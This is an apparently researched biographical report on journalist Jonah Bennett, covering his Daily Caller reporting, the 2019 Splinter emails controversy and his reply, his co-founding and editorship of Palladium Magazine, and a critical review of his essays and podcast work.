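# Jonah Bennett: journalism career, co-founding of Palladium Magazine and published work

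## Bennett's career according to biographical notes and mastheads

Jonah Bennett is a consultant and former national security reporter who co-founded Palladium Magazine with Wolf Tivy in September 2018 and served as its editor-in-chief. Palladium publishes long-form reporting and essays on the future of governance, which it calls "governance futurism", and describes itself as non-partisan. Most of the evidence about Bennett's career comes from biographical notes, podcast descriptions and Palladium's masthead, which lists its editors and their titles. These sources are close to the events, but they are brief and mostly promotional, and some are undated.

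### Palladium and its publisher

The American Governance Foundation, a US nonprofit with public charity status, publishes Palladium from San Francisco. Palladium says its money comes from readers and philanthropic grants. It publishes new long articles each week, free and without advertising, and gives grants for outside research and reporting. In January 2026 Palladium announced that a sponsor called Pardon would underwrite a year of its work. These statements describe the present arrangement, so it is unclear whether the foundation already published the magazine when Bennett was editor.

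Members also receive a quarterly print edition. Palladium's *Why We Launched the Print Renaissance* lists a basic subscription at $60 a month. For $200 a month, a member also gets priority invitations to events and access to out-of-print issues, and for $1,000 a month, a complete print collection and private calls with the editors. The editors presented print as a way to draw better writing from contributors and to fund the magazine without advertisements. Each issue has a theme. The fifth, *Centralizing Society*, came out in May 2022, and the nineteenth, *Long History*, in November 2025.

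### Journalism, a think tank and graduate study

The main source for the years before Palladium is *Jonah Bennett*, an undated biographical note on Flux, a website of political essays and podcasts. According to the note, Bennett spent four years in national security journalism, had "a brief interlude at a think tank", and then founded Palladium with Tivy. The only date in the note is September 2018. Counting back four years and a short gap from then puts the start of his journalism in about 2014, or earlier if he had breaks between jobs.

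Flux does not name the employer. Bennett spent at least part of the four years reporting for the Daily Caller, a conservative US news site co-founded by Tucker Carlson. In August 2019, Splinter News covered that work in a report on emails from a private white nationalist group chat. *Daily Caller has published white supremacists, anti-Semites, and bigots*, by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, summarised the report and included Bennett's reply that he had "never been a white nationalist".

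Bennett's note does not name the think tank either. A participant in a 2019 online discussion called Bennett a former employee of Leverage Research, a nonprofit research organisation, but gave no dates or job title. Leverage could be the think tank, or Bennett could have worked there at another time. Neither Bennett's note nor Palladium's masthead mentions Leverage, so the claim lacks first-hand support.

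Flux also describes Bennett as a graduate student in international relations working on a thesis. His main interests were democratic peace theory (the claim that democracies almost never go to war with one another), political theory, liberalism and ethnic conflict. He published an essay on democratic peace theory in Palladium in October 2018, during the magazine's first weeks. The note doesn't give his university, degree title or year, and it is unclear whether he finished. There is no first-hand confirmation of an undergraduate degree.

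### The founding of Palladium

Bennett's and Tivy's accounts of why they started the magazine differ in emphasis. In the Flux note, Palladium is an answer to a shortage of "responsible, high-quality work" in the media, a reason a working journalist might have. Tivy's longer account, which he gave to the podcaster Will Jarvis in *Governance Futurism with Wolf Tivy* in May 2021, has little to do with journalism.

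Tivy trained as a mechanical engineer in Canada and worked on fuel cells and other green technology. He came to think that engineers already knew how to solve the biggest problems and that something else was holding progress back. Between about 2011 and 2013, by his own account, he took up new ideas that changed his view of the world, and he gradually concluded that the obstacle was governance. He and his friends considered starting a company or a political movement, or arguing their case in public. They decided that nobody had a good model of how to run a civilisation, and that they had to work one out before trying to build institutions or persuade people in power.

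Palladium was to be the flagship magazine of this group. Tivy told Jarvis that they wanted to offer a view outside the mainstream without drifting into the fringe, and that they started with problems and had no finished solutions. On Other Life, a podcast about philosophy and social science, Tivy also discussed how a network of outsider institutions might "reboot" the US government and why Palladium is a nonprofit.

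The two accounts are compatible but suggest different roles for Bennett. In the Flux account, he was a reporter with four years' experience who saw a gap in the press and helped to fill it. In Tivy's, the magazine grew out of an existing circle that included Bennett. Tivy's account is more detailed, but he gave it almost three years after the founding, as the magazine's editor-in-chief, when he had reason to stress his own network. Neither account describes how the founders divided the work in 2018.

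Tivy said that he, Bennett and Ash Milton all came from Vancouver, as did many of Palladium's best writers. He said a group of ambitious young people there had found one another partly by chance and partly online. Milton joined the work almost from the start, according to Tivy, and became an editor and a co-host of the podcast.

Palladium and Tivy both give 2018 as the year of the founding, so the year is firm. The month comes from Flux, and Bennett's earliest signed article supports it. *Jonah Bennett*, Palladium's page of his writing, dates that article 29 September 2018. The Palladium Podcast came later, with Palladium's Apple Podcasts listing showing it as active from 2019 to 2023. It had reached its thirteenth episode by 8 July 2019.

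### The end of Bennett's editorship

The Flux note lists Bennett as a "former editor-in-chief" without giving dates, so it is unclear whether he held the post from the start. The end of his tenure is easier to place because other people's descriptions of the editors are dated.

The latest dated source that describes Bennett as editor-in-chief is Catholic Culture's *Fostering Responsible Elites*, a podcast episode of 12 November 2019 with him as the guest. It came out about three months after Splinter's report, so he did not lose the title right away. Neither Bennett's note nor Tivy's interview with Jarvis gives a reason for his later departure.

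| Date | Person and title or role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2019 | Bennett, editor-in-chief | Catholic Culture |
| 25 February 2020 | Bennett, podcast interviewer with Tivy | Palladium |
| 22 March 2020 | Tivy, senior editor | Palladium |
| 17 April 2020 | Tivy, Milton and Matt Ellison, editors | Palladium |
| 24 May 2021 | Tivy, editor-in-chief | Jarvis |
| 24 November 2026 | Samo Burja, editor-in-chief; Tivy, editor-at-large and founder | Palladium |

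Bennett therefore gave up the post between 12 November 2019 and 24 May 2021. He had also left the editorial team by the later date, since Tivy told Jarvis that the team now consisted of himself and Milton.

If Tivy took over directly from Bennett, the change came after 22 March 2020, when a Palladium episode description still called Tivy "senior editor". This inference would not hold if the post was vacant for a time, if someone else held it in between, or if the description used an old title. The April 2020 line about "Palladium editors" does not help date the change, because it introduces that episode's three participants and may not be a full list of the staff.

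Bennett's podcast appearances fall in the early part of the period. He took part in all nine episodes that Palladium released between 8 July and 29 November 2019, usually with Tivy, Milton or both. He appeared in two of the five episodes from January and February 2020, the second of which was an interview about banking in East Africa. None of the fifteen episode descriptions that Palladium published between 2 March and 5 June 2020 mentions him, and Tivy and Milton hosted those episodes.

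The podcast record and the titles are both consistent with Bennett withdrawing in the spring of 2020, though he could have kept editing the magazine after he stopped recording the podcast. Palladium still lists Bennett, Tivy and Milton as hosts of the podcast, which ran until 2023, but that description covers the whole series and does not show who hosted in its last years.

The quarterly print edition, which is now central to the membership scheme, seems to have started after Bennett's editorship. The fifth edition came out in May 2022, so at four issues a year the first would have appeared in about spring 2021, when Tivy was probably already in charge. Bennett's time as editor coincided with the early website and the first year or so of the podcast.

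### Later editors and Bennett's present position

Tivy's term as editor-in-chief ended between May 2021 and November 2026. The masthead of 24 November 2026 lists Samo Burja, an early guest on the podcast, as editor-in-chief, and Tivy as editor-at-large and founder. Palladium names Bismarck Analysis as its partner for daily operations, editorial work and social media, and Asimov Collective as its partner for the design of the print edition.

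The masthead has one more title for a founder, "Editor Emeritus and Founder". No name appears beside it in the copy of 24 November 2026, so that copy does not establish a current title for Bennett.

The Flux note is the only first-hand source on what Bennett has done since leaving the editorship. It describes him as a consultant who advises several companies, but names no clients or firm. Because it calls him a former editor-in-chief, Flux must have published that wording after November 2019, but it could date from 2020 or several years later. The note also mentions what Bennett enjoys "when he's not editing or working on his thesis", which doesn't quite fit with his being a former editor. Someone may have updated an older biography and left that line in, or Bennett may have been editing something else by then. Either way, the note is weak evidence for what he does today, and his current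 post is undocumented.

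## Reporting at the Daily Caller and the 2019 Splinter investigation

Bennett was a reporter for the Daily Caller from June 2014 to January 2018, according to the LinkedIn profile that Media Matters cites. That is about three years and seven months, so the four years in the Flux note could refer to the same job. He may also have spent a few months at another outlet.

The site was four years old when he joined and had become profitable by 2012. Bennett worked there during the last two and a half years of the Obama administration and the first year of Trump's.

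A limited search found none of Bennett's bylined articles, so the dates of his first and last pieces are unknown. He could still have written many, since Media Matters credits another Caller reporter with more than 2,000 articles between May 2014 and January 2017, or about two a day.

The Flux note is the only evidence that Bennett's beat was "national security", a term that could cover the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, terrorism or foreign policy. It is also unclear how much of his work was original reporting and how much summarised other outlets, or whether he also wrote for the affiliated Daily Caller News Foundation.

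Bennett left the Daily Caller about eight months before he co-founded Palladium and 19 months before the Splinter report. Neither Flux nor Media Matters gives a reason for his departure. If Flux lists his jobs in order, he worked at the unnamed think tank between leaving the Daily Caller and co-founding Palladium.

### The Splinter report and Bennett's reply

On 29 August 2019, when Bennett was editor-in-chief of Palladium, Splinter published Hannah Gais's investigation of a private email group called "Morning Hate". The Star Tribune's *Bloomington think tank parts ways with academic over racist e-mails* (2019) described racist and homophobic messages from 2015 to 2018 and an apology from one participant, John Elliott, but did not mention Bennett.

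Gais alleged that Bennett "repeatedly used his perch at the site" to bring extremist views into the Daily Caller, according to National Memo's *Leaked E-Mails Show Links Between Racist Networks And ‘Mainstream’ Conservatives*. Media Matters says Bennett himself described doing so in the emails. Neither identifies an article he slanted, so readers have no way to check the claim.

The individual emails that Splinter describes show less. Elliott sent one with an anti-Semitic subject line to Bennett and many others, which shows that Bennett was on the list, but not how he responded. In another, Bennett called the conservative movement "extremely vulnerable to outside subversion".

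Bennett denied to Splinter that he had ever been a white nationalist and said he had "hammed it up in sometimes regrettable and cynical ways" to suit the tone of the list. A participant in an online discussion a few days later reported that Bennett had also said he was befriending members to gather information about them and their movement. Bennett's quoted reply doesn't mention this or address the allegation about his articles. None of these accounts includes a response from Palladium or the Daily Caller about him.

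## Articles and podcasts at Palladium

Palladium lists four articles by Bennett, dated between 29 September 2018 and 21 June 2019. Two are essays about liberalism and the US-led international order, one is a report from the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the last analyses US policy towards the Chinese technology company Huawei. Bennett was still editor-in-chief in November 2019, five months after the latest listed article. His podcast work ran from February 2019 to March 2020.

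### The post-liberal synthesis

Bennett set out the magazine's purpose in its opening article, *Towards the Post-Liberal Synthesis* (2018). He wrote as "we", on behalf of Palladium, so it is hard to separate his own views from his colleagues'.

He uses "liberalism" to mean individual rights, free markets, free speech, democracy and limited government, together with newer commitments to social justice and equality. He also uses it to mean the international order built on those ideas. He lists signs that this order is failing, including falling belief in democracy among the young, distrust of institutions, economic stagnation, the long War on Terror and the success of authoritarian China.

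Bennett considers several ways this could end. The crisis could pass. An accident, such as a lost war, could bring the order down without proving its ideas wrong. Or liberalism itself could have a flaw that creates problems liberals cannot notice or solve. In that case, he argues, defending it harder would be futile, and a collapse with nothing to replace it could bring terrorism, tyranny, poverty or full-scale war. He therefore bets that liberalism is flawed but that people can upgrade or replace it in an orderly way.

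Bennett calls the replacement for liberalism the "post-liberal synthesis". It would keep liberalism's main achievements and take in criticisms from left and right, on subjects from capitalism and oppression to secularism and paper money. It would start from how power works in practice rather than from thought experiments about a state of nature. Bennett expects it to have faults and eventually need replacing, but wants it to be coherent enough to inspire belief, "especially among the elite".

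He gives Palladium a more modest task. He asks its writers to study which institutions and countries are rising or declining, and why systems break down. He also asks them to read the liberal tradition from the American founding to the European Union, and to look for usable ideas among liberalism's opponents.

Bennett never says what the flaw is. He writes that the editors have "suspicions" but that the subject needs more careful treatment than one essay allows. Without a named flaw, the symptoms he lists fit a temporary crisis as well as an internal failure. The essay gives a reason to investigate liberalism's weaknesses but little evidence that they are fatal.

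It nevertheless had a lasting influence on the magazine. In an essay for the first print edition, Tivy credited it with launching Palladium's project of governance futurism. Bennett was still promoting the synthesis in November 2019, when he discussed it on Catholic Culture's podcast.

### Democratic peace theory

Two weeks after the opening essay, Bennett wrote about democratic peace theory, one of the main arguments for spreading liberal democracy. In *The Rise and Fall of Liberal Democratic Peace Theory* (2018), he mostly attacks the claim that liberal institutions or values cause peace between democracies, which is a stronger claim than that democracies have been at peace with each other.

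*The Myth of the Democratic Peace* (2002), a critical account from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says supporters trace the idea to a 1795 essay by Immanuel Kant. It became more popular after the political scientist Michael Doyle revived Kant's argument in the 1980s. The main evidence is the historical record. Doyle claimed that no liberal democracy had fought another since 1816, and Bennett accepts that the democracies of Europe and North America have had about 70 years of exceptional peace.

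He objects that scholars have had to keep narrowing the claim. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that democracies are as likely as other states to go to war overall. There were few democracies before 1945, so the lack of wars between them in that period may mean little. Critics have also suggested about 50 exceptions, and defenders have answered some by excluding young or partly free democracies. Peru and Ecuador, for example, fought when both were democracies, but some scholars reply that democracy had not had time to take effect. Bennett concludes that the theory is now much closer to trivial than it was at first.

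This goes too far. If mature democracies have not fought one another since 1945, that still needs an explanation. Farber and Gowa's result also does not count against Doyle, whose claim is about pairs of democracies. His theory allows for wars between democracies and dictatorships, and Doyle (2024), in *Why They Don't Fight*, again acknowledged that liberal and authoritarian states can come into conflict.

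Bennett's statistical objection is better. War is rare, so a small group of countries could avoid it by chance. He compares this to lightning, which strikes people all the time but has never struck any of his friends.

#### Bennett's reply to Doyle

Most of the article is about Doyle's explanation of the peace, which Bennett takes from a later paper, "Three Pillars of the Liberal Peace". Doyle's pillars are accountability to voters, respect for other free societies, and trade, and he holds that all three must operate together.

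Bennett disputes the idea that accountability stops leaders from starting wars whose harm falls on other people. He argues that voters know little about foreign policy and often blame politicians for the wrong things. Some have punished US governors for changes in world oil prices, and others have voted leaders out over droughts and floods. He also cites Sebastian Rosato's figures on what happened to leaders after wars. Democratic and autocratic leaders were about equally likely to lose office after a defeat, but 29% of the autocrats were also killed, jailed or exiled, while none of the democratic leaders were. After costly wars that did not end in defeat, 35% of autocrats lost office, compared with 27% of democratic leaders.

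The figures on removal are more relevant than those on punishment, because voters can remove a leader but can't exile one. They still support Bennett, since they don't show that democratic leaders run a greater risk of removal. But they cover wars against all kinds of opponents, and a leader might expect more trouble at home for attacking a fellow democracy.

Doyle's second pillar is that liberal states respect other societies that also respect individual rights. Bennett answers with Christopher Layne's study of three crises that nearly led to war: the United States and Britain in 1861, Britain and France in 1898, and France and Germany in 1923. Layne found that the public was not peaceful and that leaders made threats, so shared values did not explain the outcome. Bennett also lists US interventions against governments he considers at least partly democratic, including Iran in 1953, Guatemala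 in 1954 and Chile in 1973.

Doyle has replied that some of these countries were not fully democratic and that the operations were covert. In Bennett's view, anyone who appeals to secrecy is admitting that the mechanism has limited power. But the secrecy could also support Doyle, since leaders who expected no objections at home would have had less reason to hide the operations. Bennett is also strict in counting even a few failures against the mechanism, since a theory about what democracies tend to do can survive some exceptions.

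Bennett says that the evidence on trade is mixed and that illiberal states trade too. The second point doesn't weaken Doyle's argument much, because Doyle doesn't claim that trade is enough by itself. But Doyle's explanation requires all the pillars to work together, which helps Bennett elsewhere, because the whole explanation fails if either accountability or shared values fails.

#### The American order as an alternative

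Bennett's own explanation is US power. He asks what it would take for Germany to invade Greece. Germany's armed forces could not sustain such a war, and other NATO members would have to defend Greece. Germany would also need a new and aggressive political elite, which the United States has worked since 1945 to prevent. In the case of France, nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Few of these obstacles have much to do with liberal principles.

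He also argues that the same power helped make these countries liberal. In his account, becoming a liberal democracy after 1945 was almost indistinguishable from joining the US-led order. Peace and democracy would then go together because both came from American dominance.

This kind of explanation has academic support. In *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, McDonald (2015) argued that the apparent peace among democracies since the First World War came from settlements between great powers rather than from democratic institutions. The article came out three years before Bennett's, which does not cite it. McDonald's argument also covers the years between the world wars, when there was no American-led order of the kind Bennett describes.

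The strongest evidence on the other side is a statistical analysis by Imai and Lo (2021), *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*. They calculated that a hidden cause could explain away the link between democracy and peace only if it were at least 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs of countries. This makes chance or a minor overlooked factor an unlikely explanation. The US-led order could in principle be such a cause, since so many democracies belong to it, but Bennett does not measure its effect.

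Bennett recognises part of this difficulty, writing that democracy and membership of the American order spread together, so their effects are hard to separate. This is as much a problem for his explanation as for Doyle's. He therefore concludes cautiously that theorists "may soon have to confront the possibility" that liberal democracies are just the type of regime that the American order prefers. Palladium's summary of the article omits this caution and states that the peace "has little to do with anything inherent in liberalism".

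His case therefore plausibly explains peace in Western Europe since 1945, but it does not show that democracy played no part. Scholars still disagree about democratic peace theory. Doyle defended it in 2024, while Walt wrote about its rise and possible fall in *Democratic Peace Theory, R.I.P* (2025).

### Davos

*A Trip Behind the Spectacle at Davos* (2019) is the only one of the four articles based on in-person reporting. Bennett got a pass through "some well-connected friends", spent a week at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting and took photographs.

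Bennett describes two groups that rarely mixed. World leaders and top chief executives wore white badges and attended the official forum. Most other visitors had hotel badges, which admitted them to events in the surrounding hotels. People came to see busy friends, improve their CVs or fit dozens of business meetings into a few days. Bennett found no single global agenda behind the events. In his view, causes got onto the programme because their supporters had won political fights elsewhere.

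Bennett thought most of the panels were useless. At one, a spiritual teacher called "Mother Ocean" told listeners not to use their intellect. Two others interested him as signs of future policy. At one of these, a UN official suggested giving firefighters insurers' medical data so they would know which homes to evacuate first, and said people had a right to have their data used this way. Bennett wondered whether they could opt out. At the other, a session on health data, participants generally agreed that insurers should charge people more for their behaviour but not for their genes. He noted that genetic data might one day predict behaviour too.

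Bennett's main argument in the article is that the powerful absorb radical movements by praising them and giving their leaders status, which he calls "recuperation". The historian Rutger Bregman attacked the guests for avoiding taxes, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg blamed members of her audience for climate change, yet both got a warm reception. Bennett thinks the bargain can be rational for activists, who gain contacts and may achieve some of their aims.

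Applause is weak evidence for this. It shows that the criticism did not offend the audience, but not that it had no effect on taxes or climate policy. Bennett does not examine whether it did. He refers to a video of Bregman's speech that was circulating online.

His conclusion about elites is also narrower than Palladium's summary suggests. The summary calls Davos "a gathering full of uninspired strivers", but in the article Bennett applies that judgement mainly to attendees with hotel badges, especially young people in consulting, finance and public relations. He says the important business happened in the official congress centre and at private meetings and parties, but he describes no session inside the centre. He also met people he considered talented, enjoyed himself and said he would go again.

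### The Huawei ban

Bennett's last listed article, *The US Ban on Huawei Is Creating a Multipolar World* (2019), is the closest to the national security beat he covered as a reporter. In May 2019, the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, which barred American companies from selling it goods, including advanced chips, without permission. Bennett argues that the motive was national security, not trade.

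He reaches this conclusion by elimination. The ban reduced American chip sales, so it did not reduce the trade deficit. It also hit one company with few US customers and left other Chinese phone makers alone. Huawei was a leading maker of 5G network equipment, which a foreign government might use for spying, but the United States could have dealt with that risk at home by keeping Huawei out of its networks.

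Bennett therefore looks to Europe, where Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had all refused to exclude Huawei despite American lobbying. Cutting off Huawei's chip supply would make it an unreliable supplier and push those countries towards Ericsson and Nokia. He infers that what he calls the "national security state" turned to the ban because lobbying had failed.

In the article, Bennett names no security agency or official behind the decision and cites no interviews or documents. He admits that he would need to see a pattern of similar actions, and trace it to particular people, before he could be sure.

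Other evidence supports his timing. On 24 April 2019, about a month before the ban, Fortune (2019) reported that Washington had failed to persuade governments and phone companies to drop Huawei, which had signed 40 contracts for 5G equipment. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, later wrote that Matt Pottinger, the top China expert on the National Security Council, was gloomy that same day about Britain's decision to use Huawei. Pottinger had spent two years pushing for a tougher policy on China.

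The article is also wrong about Britain. Bennett writes that American lobbying had kept Huawei's network equipment out of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But the British networks EE and Vodafone were using it, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. Three days before Bennett's article came out, CER's *Huawei, my way or the highway* (2019) noted reports that Britain planned to allow some of the company's 5G equipment. The mistake doesn't hurt his main argument, because if lobbying had failed even with one of America's closest allies, Washington had more reason to try something stronger.

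#### The forecast of Chinese independence

Bennett predicted that the ban would help the United States for several years but hurt it later. He compared America's control of advanced chips to the power of the oil exporters in 1973, because a country targeted with either would learn to do without the supply. China already had plans for a chip industry, but he thought a direct attack on a leading company would create the political will to spend tens of billions of dollars and accept losses. He expected the world to end up with two largely independent supply chains, and thought it would then be harder for the United States to cut other countries off.

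By late 2026 he was right about the direction. In December, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

But China had not caught up. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. Huawei made far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips used more energy for the same work.

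These facts test only part of the forecast. Bennett was writing about chips for phones and networks, and did not mention AI chips. Working Chinese chips also do not prove that their supply chain is independent, and he set no date for that independence. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from the 2019 ban, since China had made chips a priority before then.

### The podcast

Bennett appeared in 22 of the first 28 numbered episodes of the Palladium Podcast. These seven, from Palladium's episode lists, show the range of subjects.

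| Date | Subject | Bennett's part |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2019 | The magazine's opening article, Davos and geoengineering | Discussion with Tivy and Milton |
| 20 May 2019 | Botswana, and Chinese investment in Africa | Interviewed Samo Burja with Tivy |
| 3 June 2019 | Charter cities, which are new cities with many of their own rules | Interviewed Mark Lutter, who ran a research centre on the subject, with Tivy and Milton |
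| 17 June 2019 | Artificial general intelligence, AI and unemployment | Interviewed Nick Cassimatis, a former AI professor, with Tivy |
| 24 June 2019 | The Huawei ban | Discussed his own article with Tivy and Milton |
| 29 November 2019 | Mariana Mazzucato's book *The Value of Everything* | Discussed Milton's review with Milton and Tivy |
| 13 March 2020 | Nkwashi, a new city in Zambia | Interviewed its developer, Mwiya Musokotwane, alone |

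The episode notes list subjects and participants but do not attribute opinions to Bennett. His positions are clearest in the episodes about his own articles. The discussion of Mazzucato's book covered how states create wealth and whether finance is productive, but Milton wrote the review of the book, so the review's judgements are not evidence of Bennett's views.

The guests fit the plan he set out in 2018 to look for places where new forms of government were working. Besides covering Botswana and Zambia, he and Tivy interviewed Sean Pawley in February 2020 about Rwanda's development on a model like Singapore's.

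The Zambia interview was the only one of the first 28 episodes that Bennett hosted alone. It was also his last known appearance, which was therefore in mid-March 2020 rather than late February. Palladium's list of numbered episodes does not show him returning by 30 October.

Bennett published almost nothing about AI at Palladium. The four articles mention it once, when he notes that it "featured strongly" at Davos. The notes for the Cassimatis interview don't include his views on AI. Tivy hosted the later episodes on AI strategy and on AI as a "superweapon" without him.
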